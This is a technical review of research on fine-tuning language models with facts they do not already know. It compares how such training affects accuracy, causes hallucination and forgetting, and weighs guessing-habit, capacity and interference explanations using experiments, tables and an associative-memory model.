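The real repeated-question test is more lenient than this, because many answers that fail to support a claim don't contradict it. Of Qwen's answers, 25% were unrelated to the claim and 12% contradicted it. The two tests suit different purposes. Gekhman and colleagues wanted a set of unknown facts with few known ones mixed in. Becker and colleagues wanted training answers that contained only facts the model could recall reliably, and training on them did reduce false claims. Their test may label a claim "unknown" even if the model gets it right half the time, so the two studies' results for "unknown" facts are not directly comparable.

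### Inventing the facts

Researchers can avoid much of this uncertainty by inventing facts. A model cannot have read about Bergadena, a town that Kaplan and colleagues made up, so any correct answer it gives about the town before fine-tuning must be a guess. Researchers can also choose how many facts to create, how often each answer occurs and how closely the invented names resemble real ones.

Gekhman and colleagues considered using invented facts but decided against it. Facts about invented subjects would cover only a small part of what a model may learn in practice, because most new facts concern subjects it has already learned something about. A model might have learned who Barack Obama is but not where he was born. If the subject is real and only the answer is invented, the training may contradict something the model has already learned. For example, if it has learned Obama's birthplace,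 teaching it that he was born in London would test how it replaces a fact rather than how it adds one.

The choice of invented names can also affect the result. The damage from Kaplan and colleagues' training depended on whether the new names looked like real place names. Invented facts are best for establishing a mechanism, and real facts are best for estimating how much it matters with ordinary training data. A finding is more convincing if it holds for both.

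### Stored but not recalled

All the tests that depend on a model's answers leave open the possibility that it has stored a fact and can't retrieve it. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such cases by measuring whether a model could rank a correct answer above wrong ones. They define its knowledge of a question as

K = correctly ranked pairs / all pairs of one correct and one wrong answer

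The value depends on how the answers are scored. Three scores used the model's output probabilities: the probability of the whole answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True). These were compared with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether an answer is correct. The probe was trained on separate questions so it could not learn the test answers.

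One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine with the same number, and Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. The two correct candidates and four wrong ones formed eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Ranking by the answer's probability got three pairs right, ranking by P(True) got five, and ranking by the probe got all eight.

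K was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities, across about 1,700 questions and three open models with seven to nine billion parameters. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced it in 1,000 samples. SliCK, which uses 160 samples at a lower temperature, would very probably classify these facts as Unknown.

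A perfect ranking is stronger evidence when there are more wrong candidates. A random score would put the correct answer above 100 wrong ones about 1% of the time, but above four wrong ones 20% of the time. The probe's training also makes it less likely that the probe merely learned to favour probable answers. Its examples of correct answers were the model's own greedy answers, so a probe that had learned this would have given low ranks to answers the model never produced.

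P(True) did better than the other two output-based scores in every setting. This fits the earlier comparison with SliCK if P(True) detects facts that a model can recognise but not produce. P(True) would then be worse at predicting what a model will answer, but better at measuring what it has stored.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separate storage from recall without looking inside the model. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and tested each in two ways:

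- The model counts as having stored a fact if it can supply the missing answer when given the passage that leads up to it, either by continuing the text or by answering a question about it. It needs to be right more than half the time on either task.
- It counts as knowing the fact if it is right more than half the time on each of four questions without the passage. Two ask for the answer in the direction of the original text, and two ask in reverse.

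For example, a model might be able to say that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club but fail to say which famous band played its first gig there. By this definition, the fact does not count as known to the model.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. When models designed for reasoning could work through a question before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not directly recall, and at most 20% of the facts they had apparently not stored. The questions need no chain of deductions, so Calderon and colleagues argue that the extra steps mainly help the model retrieve facts it has already stored.

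Part of the gap comes from the definitions. A fact counts as stored if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it answers all four questions correctly, so a model that misses one question counts as unable to recall the fact. The passage, typically about 100 words long, may also help the model infer an answer it has not stored, although the researchers tried to select facts that the passage would not reveal. But the definitions alone do not easily explain the pattern for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro was almost as likely to have stored facts from the least-visited fifth of Wikipedia pages as from the most-visited fifth (94.5% against 99.5%). Yet it could directly recall 63% of the stored rare facts, compared with 85% of the stored popular ones.

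These figures do not carry over to the smaller models used in most fine-tuning experiments. In the Gemma 3 family, the model with one billion parameters had not stored 85% of the facts, and the model with 27 billion had still not stored 23%. Using facts from Wikipedia also favours the models, because developers are likely to include it in pre-training. When a small model fails on an obscure fact, it may well not have stored it.

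If a model already stores a fact labeled "Unknown", fine-tuning on that fact may teach the model to recall it rather than to store it. For example, a base model might complete a passage about Konopka's research with the word "geneticist" but never give that answer when asked the question on its own. Learning to recall the fact might require a smaller change to the parameters than storing a new one would. A correct answer after fine-tuning would not show whether the model had stored a new fact or learned to recall an existing one.

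Sampling more answers before fine-tuning would not show for certain whether a fact is new, because the models in *Inside-Out* failed to produce many facts in 1,000 attempts. Researchers could divide SliCK's Unknown examples further by giving the base model Calderon and colleagues' passage test before training. Facts the model missed on both tests would be better candidates for new knowledge, though researchers can be certain that a fact was not already stored only if it was invented.

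## What happens to accuracy when a model is trained on facts it does not know?

Gekhman and colleagues used their SliCK categories to build training sets with different numbers of unknown facts. They fine-tuned the base version of PaLM 2-S, the middle of five sizes of Google's 2023 language model. The training questions covered 12 randomly chosen relations, which are types of fact such as a birthplace, a spouse or a record label. Every training set had 6,142 examples with the same mix of relations, so a set with more unknown examples had fewer known ones.

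Each run lasted 50 epochs, or passes through the training set. After each epoch, the researchers measured accuracy on a separate development set. Early stopping means ending training when that accuracy peaks, which usually happened after five to ten epochs. The test questions covered the same 12 relations as the training set but different subjects.

Test accuracy was lower when the training set contained more unknown examples, regardless of how long training lasted. Longer training usually widened the gap. When half the examples were unknown, accuracy fell from 43.0% at early stopping to 38.8% after 50 epochs. When all of them were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. The model trained on the half-unknown set attempted every test question at both points, so its drop in accuracy came entirely from giving more wrong answers.

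### Neutral early, harmful late

A model trained on a set with more unknown examples might do worse simply because the set has fewer known ones. To check this, Gekhman and colleagues copied each training set and deleted the unknown examples from the copy. If a set was 25% unknown, its copy kept only the other 75% of the examples.

At early stopping, models trained on the full sets and models trained on the filtered copies had almost identical accuracy, so the unknown examples neither helped nor hurt. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the full sets were less accurate, and the gap grew in proportion to the share of unknown examples. The models trained on the filtered copies lost very little accuracy between early stopping and epoch 50, so long training alone does not explain the damage.

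The timing differs because the model takes much longer to fit unknown examples (answer those training questions correctly) than known ones. It fitted most of the unknown examples between early stopping and the fiftieth epoch, while its test accuracy declined. The conclusions were the same when the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, was ten times higher or ten times lower.

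The unknown examples were neutral at early stopping only in the sense that deleting them made no difference. Replacing them with known ones could still help. The best set made entirely of known facts reached 43.6% accuracy at early stopping, about six points more than the set made entirely of unknown facts. A developer with a fixed budget for written answers would therefore lose some accuracy by spending it on facts the model does not know, even with well-timed early stopping.

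### A linear model of the damage

Gekhman and colleagues recorded three numbers after every epoch of every mixture run: the test accuracy, the number of known examples the model had fitted and the number of unknown examples it had fitted. They then fitted a linear regression to these measurements:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (fitted known examples / all training examples) − 8.3 × (fitted unknown examples / all training examples)

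The equation accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy (R² = 0.86). In the half-unknown set, neither fraction can exceed 0.5, so fitting all the unknown examples should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or 4.15 points. Measured accuracy fell 4.2 points from early stopping to the fiftieth epoch.

The match does not test the equation independently, because the half-unknown runs were among the data used to fit it. The model had also fitted a few unknown examples by the early-stopping point, so the predicted further loss should be slightly below 4.15 points. The equation also underestimates accuracy by about 2.4 points both before and after that loss. It predicts 40.6% with all the known examples fitted and none of the unknown ones, and 36.4% with everything fitted.

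The coefficient implies that when the model learned the 3,071 unknown facts in the half-unknown set, it lost about 435 correct test answers (4.15% of the 10,481 questions), or roughly one for every seven new facts. That rate applies to this model and this mix of questions, and the experiment gives no reason to expect the same rate in fine-tuning generally.

The regression also does not show how unknown examples reduce accuracy. Comparing each set with its filtered copy is a controlled test, and it supports the claim that the unknown examples cause the damage. But as the model fits more of them, it gets more practice at answering without knowledge, it stores more new facts in parameters that also hold old ones, and its parameters move further from their pre-trained values. Either a learned habit of guessing or interference with stored facts would make accuracy fall as the number of fitted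 unknown examples rises. Separating the two requires an experiment that changes one while holding the number of learned facts constant, as Kaplan and colleagues did when they varied only the names in their invented facts.

### Which facts make the best training examples?

In the mixture runs, Gekhman and colleagues treated all known facts alike. They also trained on one SliCK category at a time, again with 6,142 examples each, and on a "natural" set with the categories in the proportions found in EntityQuestions. The table gives accuracy in per cent at early stopping and after 50 epochs.

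| Training examples | All test questions | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions | WeaklyKnown questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5 → 40.0 | 98.7 → 98.4 | 60.1 → 58.8 | 9.0 → 8.5 |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6 → 43.2 | 98.4 → 97.5 | 69.9 → 68.2 | 12.1 → 12.9 |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2 → 35.4 | 95.0 → 73.5 | 59.2 → 55.8 | 8.6 → 17.2 |
| Unknown | 37.5 → 25.8 | 95.6 → 55.8 | 52.9 → 36.6 | 6.5 → 12.2 |
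| Natural mix | 43.5 → 41.8 | 98.0 → 95.5 | 67.6 → 61.7 | 14.1 → 14.8 |

Training on MaybeKnown facts, which the model recalls only some of the time, gave accuracy about three points higher than training on HighlyKnown facts, which it already answers correctly under every prompt. Most of that advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, where accuracy was almost ten points higher. A likely reason is that MaybeKnown examples give the model practice at recalling facts it doesn't recall reliably, whereas HighlyKnown examples teach it little beyond the format.

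Kaplan and colleagues found that training only on well-known facts also reduced accuracy on facts the model knew weakly. Their base model answered about 15–17% of WeaklyKnown questions correctly. After training on HighlyKnown facts alone, it answered only 4–5% correctly, compared with about 14% after training on a mixture of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts.

Training on the Unknown set reduced accuracy most on facts the model had known well. At early stopping, the model still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly, so it had learned the answer format without any known examples. By the fiftieth epoch, it answered 55.8% correctly. It lost about 980 correct answers in the HighlyKnown category and 440 in the MaybeKnown category, and gained about 200 in the other two. Some of those gains may be lucky guesses, and others may be facts the base model held but could not produce.

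Training on WeaklyKnown facts also reduced accuracy on HighlyKnown questions, to 73.5%. The base model had at least occasionally produced the correct answers to WeaklyKnown questions, so training on a fact can reduce accuracy even if the fact is not entirely new to the model. The linear equation is inaccurate here because it does not distinguish among known facts. It would predict 44.2% for any fully fitted set of them, but the measured results ranged from 35.4% to 43.2%.

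### Seven relations the model was not trained on

Gekhman and colleagues tested whether the damage extended to other types of question. They took the 12 relations in EntityQuestions that they had not trained on and removed five that overlapped too closely with the training relations, which left seven relations and 5,848 test questions. The questions were about who owns, founded, created, wrote or performed something, which company produces it, or what language it was written in.

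The pattern was the same but weaker. Adding unknown examples lowered accuracy by up to six points, compared with up to 14 on the original relations. The equation for the new relations was

accuracy = 36.2 + 3.2 × (fitted known examples / all training examples) − 3.0 × (fitted unknown examples / all training examples)

with an R² of 0.95. Learning where unfamiliar places are located could thus make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that it had probably learned a general behaviour, that of producing answers with no basis in its existing knowledge.

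The result fits that explanation, since a habit of guessing could carry over to any question, but it doesn't rule out the alternatives. The damage was less than half as large on the new relations, so much of it depended on the kind of fact in the training set. Even after the filtering, the two groups still contained some related questions. The training questions included "Where was [E] founded?" and the new ones included "Who founded [E]?", where [E] is the subject's name. Both ask about similar kinds of subject, so learning new answers to one might disturb stored answers to the other.

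### Other models

Gekhman and colleagues ran these experiments on a single model, because categorising the facts and training for 50 epochs took so much computation. They updated all the model's parameters, used only short answers, and included no other tasks such as summarising or writing code. Their accuracy scores are also a better measure of how much the model forgets than of how much it makes up. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) adds that most earlier work trained on several types of knowledge at once, which makes it hard to tell what each type contributes.

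Kaplan and colleagues' 2026 experiments largely address the concern that the evidence comes from a single model. They trained two open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and Unknown facts from four relations. Accuracy on held-out known facts fell to about 85–86%, while versions trained only on known facts stayed at 95–97%. Accuracy on MaybeKnown facts fell more, by 18–19 points in both models. Accuracy on well-known facts fell slightly less than in their 1.5-billion-parameter model, which might suggest that larger models are somewhat less affected.

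Results from much larger models give little support for that idea. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They divided EntityQuestions facts into five groups by how often the base model completed them correctly, then fine-tuned on one group at a time. The table shows two of the models after training on 1,920 facts about places. "All groups" is the average accuracy over the five groups of test facts, weighted equally, and "best known" is the accuracy on facts that the base model got right more than 75% of the time.

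| How often the base model got the training facts right | Llama 3 8B, all groups | Llama 3 8B, best known | Llama 3 70B, all groups | Llama 3 70B, best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 45.5% | 83.5% | 40.8% | 72.1% |
| 25–50% of the time | 57.5% | 90.7% | 54.9% | 85.9% |
| Over 75% of the time | 53.9% | 93.2% | 51.8% | 89.8% |

On the best-known facts, the 70-billion-parameter model trained on unknown facts scored almost 18 points below the one trained on well-known facts. The gap was about 10 points for the smaller model. On 14 types of fact absent from training, the smaller model had the larger gap, at 8.1 points compared with 6.6. Partly known facts gave the best overall results for both models, which agrees with Gekhman and colleagues' finding about MaybeKnown examples.

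### Does the damage wait until the model has learned the facts?

Ye and colleagues trained for only one epoch, so their results are hard to reconcile with the finding that unknown facts are neutral early in training. In one set of runs on Llama 3 8B, they compared training on 240 facts with training on 1,920. The larger set lowered average accuracy by 10.4 points when the facts were unknown, and raised it by 1.3 points when they were the best-known facts.

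Comparing the two studies by epochs exaggerates the conflict between their results. Ye and colleagues updated the model after every eight examples, so one pass through 1,920 facts made 240 updates. Gekhman and colleagues updated theirs after every 128 examples and needed five epochs to make as many. The two teams also chose their stopping points differently. Gekhman and colleagues took their early-stopping result from the epoch with the best development accuracy, whereas a single fixed pass may end well after that accuracy peaks.

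Still, Ye and colleagues' model saw each fact only once and had probably memorised few of them. If so, some of the damage came before the model had learned the facts. Zucchet and colleagues observed this order when they fine-tuned their small network on new invented people. Its performance on the people from pre-training dropped quickly, and it learned about the new ones more slowly. The safe period that Gekhman and colleagues found may therefore depend on the training settings, and a developer would have to test known facts throughout training to check for it.

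### When wrong answers train better than right ones

Gekhman and colleagues compared different questions, and unknown facts may differ from known ones in other ways, for instance by being more obscure. Ren, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Learning or Self-aligning?*, avoided this problem in one of their comparisons by keeping the questions the same and changing the answers. They used multiple-choice questions on medicine, history, engineering and law, and built three training sets of equal size for each base model:

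- The first contained questions the base model answered correctly.
- The second contained questions it answered wrongly, labelled with the correct answers.
- The third contained the same questions as the second, labelled with the base model's own wrong answers.

They mixed each set with an equal amount of general instruction data and trained for three epochs. The base models were Mistral 7B and the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2.

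Models trained on the first set beat those trained on the second in every comparison, by an average of 11.3 points on new questions from the same collections and 14.6 points on MMLU questions in the same subject. On MMLU questions in other subjects, the average advantage calculated from the results for individual models is 10.2 points, although the paper's text gives 14.57.

All the subject answers in the third set were false, yet models trained on it did better than models trained on the correct answers in 45 of 48 comparisons, by an average of 5 to 10 points depending on the test. Ren and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning works mainly by teaching a model to express what it already knows, and that training it on new knowledge can do more harm than good.

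Their design allows another explanation. In the second set, the correct answer is always an option that the base model would not have picked. A model could lower its loss by learning to avoid its first choice, which would reduce its accuracy on questions it knows. Training on the third set instead rewards keeping the first choice. This shortcut helps less on free-form questions, because rejecting one answer leaves thousands of others.

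Ren and colleagues also added the relevant background knowledge to the questions in the second set, which raised average accuracy across three models from 35.6% to 42.8%. This fits their view that the harm comes from making a model answer without the knowledge it needs. But the background text would also have made the model more likely to choose the correct option, and so weakened any tendency it learned to avoid its first choice.

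Ren and colleagues also mixed the second and third sets in different proportions. A mixture most often gave the highest accuracy, so matching the model's beliefs completely was not always best either. The best proportion varied with the model and subject.

### Damage from ten facts

The linear equation implies that a few new facts should do almost no harm. Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter*, found a less regular pattern when they trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 1 to 3,000 unknown facts. This model had already gone through SFT and RL, and they trained it with LoRA for ten epochs at 100 times the learning rate of Gekhman and colleagues' main runs.

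Before training, the model reliably answered 2,732 of the 21,036 test questions. After it learned ten new facts, it could no longer answer 409 of these under any of ten prompts. After 50 facts the number was 392, and after 100 it was 314. In the ten-fact runs, the model answered "Alençon", a French town, 9,393 times in about 210,000 answers. So when a training set is very small and the updates are large, the particular facts in it may matter more than their number.

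The original model declined to answer about 15% of the questions. Training on a single unknown fact cut these refusals from 3,189 to 758, and training on ten removed them entirely. The model seems to have learned to answer whether or not it knows, but training on known facts alone might have had the same effect. Every training example showed the model a short, direct answer, and Pletenev and colleagues report refusals only for runs that included unknown facts.

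## Does the model lose facts it already had?

Kaplan and colleagues compare three explanations for why learning new facts makes a model worse at questions it could already answer. The explanations differ in which new facts they predict will do the most harm.

- **A habit of answering.** Every training example rewards an answer, so the model learns to answer without recalling anything, even when it has the knowledge. Unknown facts should do similar harm whatever their subjects look like.
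- **Limited capacity.** The network has a limited amount of room, and new facts displace old ones. The damage should be widespread and should grow with the number of new facts.
- **Interference.** Learning a fact about one subject alters stored facts about subjects with similar internal representations. New facts should do little harm if their subjects look nothing like the old ones.

More than one of these could operate at once.

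The standard run used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 and four types of fact from EntityQuestions: the country a place is in, a country's capital, a work's language, and a work's country of origin. The training set had 8,000 HighlyKnown facts and 8,000 Unknown ones. The test set had other HighlyKnown facts of the same four types.

In the first one or two epochs, the model learned the answer format and reached 93% accuracy on the held-out known facts. Accuracy then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the unknown facts, and stopped falling once it had learned nearly all of them. In a repeat run without the unknown facts, held-out accuracy stayed level and finished at about 96%.

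Held-out accuracy peaked before the model had stored the new facts, which is when training most encourages guessing. This is some evidence against the explanation that the model lost accuracy by learning a habit of guessing. But the model was also learning the format during those epochs, which raises accuracy and could have hidden an early loss.

The run that trained only the attention layers is harder to explain if a habit of guessing causes the forgetting. That model learned hardly any of the unknown facts, so it could lower its loss on them only by guessing better, yet it forgot few of the facts it already had. A guessing habit can still explain the forgetting only if the habit depends on the layers that were frozen in this run.

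### A million invented towns

To distinguish between the explanations, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each one is in. They made realistic-sounding names such as Bergadena by cutting real place names into tokens and recombining them, discarding any result that was a real place. For comparison, they used random identifiers such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". They spread the answers about evenly across real countries and varied the number of new facts from a thousand to a million.

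With both kinds of name, the model learned all the new facts and kept at least 90% accuracy on the known facts in its training set, so it did learn the task. A million new facts about towns whose names looked real lowered accuracy on held-out facts by 39 points from its peak, while new facts about identifiers lowered it by no more than 4 points, however many there were.

The type of answer had little effect on how much the model forgot. The researchers repeated the million-fact runs with invented country names and with random labels in place of countries. Name-like towns caused 38 to 41 points of forgetting with every type of answer, and identifiers caused about 4.

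Two intermediate conditions replaced one or two tokens of each name-like name with pieces of random identifiers. The table compares all four conditions after training on 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine between the base model's representations of the new names and of real cities, where 1 means two representations point in the same direction and 0 means they are unrelated. The last column shows how many percentage points held-out accuracy fell.

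| New names | Similarity to real cities | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The similarities were measured in the last layer of the model before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning did not create them. The four conditions ranked in the same order at every layer after the earliest ones. A classifier trained to recognise cities also gave this order in its final layers, though only one of two smaller repeats reproduced it.

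Kaplan and colleagues also measured how far the representations of held-out places moved during training, using one minus the cosine similarity between the old and new representations at a middle layer. With both kinds of name, this drift reached about 5% in the first epoch, while the model was learning the format. It then stayed near 5% with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like towns. Interference would produce this extra drift, but that does not prove the drift caused the wrong answers, since some other change in the network could have caused both.

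### Is there room for a million facts?

The capacity explanation draws on *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024), which trained models from scratch on invented biographies and measured how much information they stored. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. Later estimates are similar or higher. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites one of about 3.6 bits by Morris and colleagues (2025).

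At 1 to 2 bits per parameter, a model with 1.5 billion parameters could hold 1.5 to 3 billion bits. For each invented place, choosing one of about 200 countries takes log₂ 200, or 7.6 bits, and recording which identifiers exist takes about 12 more by Allen-Zhu and Li's method of counting. A million places therefore need about 20 million bits, or roughly 1% of the model's capacity. Even if the model was already full, making room for these facts should displace about 1% of what it knew, far less than a 39-point loss.

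The usable capacity could be much smaller. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge after 100 exposures as they did without junk. If Qwen could use only a twentieth of its 1.5 billion bits for facts, the million places would take up about a quarter of that space.

The comparison between names is therefore better evidence than the estimate of available space. The model learned a million country assignments in both conditions, so a simple shortage of room doesn't explain why the name-like towns displaced nearly ten times as much.

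### How learning about Bergadena can change the answer for Milan

Kaplan and colleagues explain the effect of similarity by treating the model's factual recall as an associative memory, which links a representation of the subject, called a key, to a representation of the answer. Write k(x) for the key of subject x and u(y) for the vector of answer y. A matrix W stores the links, and the score of answer y for subject x is

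s(y, x) = u(y) · W k(x)

The model gives the answer with the highest score. Suppose it now trains on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece. The gradient of the usual next-token loss raises the score of Greece by an amount proportional to 1 − p(Greece), and lowers every other answer's score in proportion to its probability. One training step therefore changes the matrix by

ΔW = η [u(Greece) − ū] k(Bergadena)ᵀ

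Here η is the learning rate, and ū is the average of the answer vectors, weighted by the probabilities the model currently gives them for Bergadena. The superscript ᵀ turns the key into a row, so that the product is a matrix. Applying the changed matrix to Milan's key gives the effect on Milan:

change in s(y, Milan) = η × u(y) · [u(Greece) − ū] × k(Bergadena) · k(Milan)

Milan's key affects only the last product, which is the overlap between the two keys. Learning about Bergadena doesn't change Milan's scores if the keys are perpendicular, because the overlap is then zero, but Milan gets the full update if the keys are identical.

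Suppose η is 1, all the vectors have length 1, and the answer vectors are perpendicular to one another. Suppose also that, for Bergadena, the model gives Greece a probability of 10% and Italy 30% before the update. The update adds 0.9 × overlap to Milan's score for Greece and subtracts 0.3 × overlap from Milan's score for Italy.

| Milan's scores | Before | After, overlap 0.7 | After, overlap 0.05 |
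|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2.00 | 1.79 | 1.985 |
| Greece | 1.50 | 2.13 | 1.545 |
| Answer | Italy | Greece | Italy |

With an overlap of 0.7, Italy's lead of 0.5 becomes a deficit of 0.34, so the model places Milan in Greece. The lead falls only to 0.44 when the overlap is 0.05.

Over many new facts, the pushes partly cancel, because another invented town might be in Italy and push Milan's answer back. What remains behaves like a random walk. If M is the number of new facts, ρ is their typical overlap with the old fact and d is the number of dimensions in the keys, its typical size is proportional to

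η × ρ × √(M / d)

The model forgets the old fact when this disturbance exceeds the correct answer's lead. For 10,000 new facts, ρ√M is 70 with an overlap of 0.7 and 5 with an overlap of 0.05. With the smaller overlap, causing the same disturbance would take 196 times as many facts, or nearly two million. This would explain how a model could learn a very large number of identifiers with little damage.

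The account also predicts that facts with a smaller lead are easier to forget. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on held-out MaybeKnown facts fell by about 21 points, compared with 13 for HighlyKnown facts. The other two explanations could also explain this result, since any damage is likely to affect weakly held facts first.

Kaplan and colleagues present the account as qualitative, and several of its assumptions do not hold in their experiments. It assumes that every new fact has a different answer, but a million towns are spread across only a couple of hundred countries, so many have the same answer. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed during training, but the drift measurements show that the representations of held-out places move.

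The measured similarities don't fit the formula either, so they cannot be the overlaps ρ that determine the damage. If they were, ρ√M would be 450 for a million identifiers and 71 for 10,000 name-like towns, and the identifiers should have caused much more forgetting. Instead, the identifiers caused about 4 points of forgetting and the towns caused 10.3. The similarities do put the four kinds of name in the right order when the number of facts is the same.

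### A collapse before any learning

Zucchet and colleagues' small network forgot much faster, losing old facts before it had learned many new ones. It had 44 million parameters and had learned facts about roughly 64,000 invented people before the researchers fine-tuned it on new people only. They tested its recall of facts about each person with sentence patterns not used for that person in training, so the network could not succeed by completing a memorised sentence.

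Recall of the original people collapsed within the first few hundred steps, and the collapse was worse with more new people. The network's loss on the original people rose close to the loss of a guesser that knows nothing about any individual, but it still gave some correct answers about them, so it had not lost everything.

The researchers then mixed biographies of the original people back into the fine-tuning data, a method called replay. This helped the network recover some of the lost knowledge and reduced the final damage, but it did not prevent the initial collapse.

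In another run, fine-tuning on people already in the original training data did not cause the rapid collapse. That data included 8,000 people who appeared often and 120,000 who appeared rarely, and the network could answer only about half the questions about the rarer group. Fine-tuning on the rarer group raised that share to nearly 70%. The network would have got about half of those training answers wrong beforehand, so training on answers it cannot produce is not enough to cause the collapse. This is some evidence against the habit explanation, although the network may have partly stored facts that it could not yet recall.

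Zucchet and colleagues tracked the network's attention patterns to locate the damage and found that the patterns hardly changed. They then reproduced the main results in a much simpler network with no attention and no language, which only had to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. This network has no answer format to learn and cannot abstain, so old associations can deteriorate without any change in a model's tendency to answer.

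The keys in this small network were random, so no two were designed to be similar. But random keys of length 1 in 64 dimensions still typically overlap by about 0.125, and these small overlaps add up across thousands of keys. Storing more facts in the same dimensions therefore produces more total overlap, which makes capacity and interference harder to separate in a crowded network.

### Hidden facts and eroded facts

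In Kaplan and colleagues' runs, the model forgot old facts while it was learning new ones, whereas in the small network the old facts became inaccessible first. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), including Zucchet, offer an explanation for the difference in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They trained a small model on two groups of 2,000 invented people. The answers for group A came from one half of the possible values and those for group B from the other half, so no one in A shared a birthplace or employer with anyone in B.

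They then fine-tuned the model on 500 new people whose answers came from group B's half of the possible answers. Recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered, and then slowly declined. The model was not trained on group A again, so the facts that came back cannot have been erased. When the new people's answers came from both halves, recall of both groups declined slowly without collapsing.

The explanation again depends on overlap between keys, which share a component because all the questions are about birthplaces. Each new person's update acts partly through this component, so it affects every old person too. If all the new answers come from the same half of the values, the updates add up and raise that half's scores for everyone. Wrong answers from that half then score higher than group A's correct answers, even though the model can still tell the people in group A apart.

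Palit and colleagues tested this by averaging the change in answer scores across the old facts about each attribute, then subtracting that average from every fact's scores. This removed the collapse but not the slow decline, which they attribute to fact-specific changes that accumulate as training continues.

They attribute the recovery to normalisation, a step in which the network rescales its internal activity to a fixed size. Because the size is fixed, a large shared shift shrinks the part of the activity that distinguishes one person from another. The model needs that part to learn about each new person separately, so training eventually reverses the shift and the old answers become accessible again.

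In a further test, the researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters, on new facts and tracked its recall of 422 facts it already knew. Recall of the old facts collapsed and then recovered when the new facts were random details about invented people, but it never recovered when the new facts were about real products and their manufacturers. A product's name often hints at what kind of company makes it, so the researchers think the shared shift remained useful for predicting the new facts and training therefore did not reverse it.

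Palit and colleagues then edited the fine-tuned model. They broke the change in each weight matrix into components and removed the largest one. This restored most of the old facts lost in the product run, whereas removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Most of those facts were therefore still in the network. The edit also reduced recall of the new facts. In partly trained models, however, it preserved more old facts than ordinary training did at the same accuracy on the new ones. The evidence from pre-trained models is limited to this one, and the two sets of new facts differed in other ways besides how much the names revealed.

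This may also explain why the identifiers in Kaplan and colleagues' test did little harm despite a similarity of 0.45 to real cities. Some of that similarity probably comes from a component that nearly all subjects share. An update through this component shifts the model's answers for all old facts towards the average new answer. Because the new answers were spread about evenly over countries, these shifts would mostly cancel. The damage would then depend on how much a name-like town resembles a real one in more specific ways.

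If so, most of the forgetting in the name-like runs was the slow, fact-specific kind, which is harder to reverse. Another measurement by Kaplan and colleagues also suggests this. During ordinary fine-tuning on name-like towns, the held-out places changed position relative to one another as well as moving together.

### Could a guessing habit pass the identifier test?

The identifier test includes only held-out facts that the base model could reliably answer, so a high score does not rule out that the model has learned to guess on unfamiliar questions. A model trained on a million identifiers might confidently name a country for every unfamiliar village and still get a perfect score on the test.

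Even as evidence about forgetting, the test is inconclusive, because a habit of guessing about only certain kinds of names could produce the same order of results as interference. Training on Bergadena could teach the model to answer questions about anything that looks like a place name, including Milan, without recalling facts. Training on "Loc_fcfb46ee" could teach it to guess about strings that begin with "Loc_" without affecting its answers about Milan. The known facts in the training set would help the model distinguish those strings from real names, because they involve real names and reward recall. Names with one or two random tokens would fall in between.

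The damage grows with the number of new facts, which could be due to either interference or a learned habit. A model should need far fewer than a million examples to learn a simple habit, so the continued growth favours interference. But a larger training set also means more updates, which could strengthen a habit.

The wrong answers would be more informative. If updates specific to individual towns cause the errors, the model should tend to place Milan in the countries of the invented towns whose representations are closest to Milan's. If the model has learned to guess, its wrong answers should follow how often each country appears in the training answers and have little connection to which invented towns are closest. The researchers could make this pattern easy to recognise by putting most of the invented towns in a few countries.

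But concentrating the new answers in a few countries would also, by Palit and colleagues' account, produce a shared shift towards those countries. The model would then place Milan in one of them whether or not it had learned to guess. A shared shift arises through overlapping representations, as interference does, but it produces wrong answers that look like blind guesses. Researchers could therefore use the pattern of errors to identify damage from similar individual towns, but not to distinguish a guessing habit from a shared shift.

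## Why do the errors spread to other questions?

A question such as "What is Ron Konopka's occupation?" gives a model two clues. The name leads to whatever the model has stored about Konopka, and the other words show that the answer is an occupation. The model guesses blindly when it gives too little weight to the name. It can still produce a plausible occupation, but it will produce much the same one for everybody. If training on unfamiliar facts lowers the weight of the name in every question worded this way, the model will also start to guess about people whose occupations it has stored.

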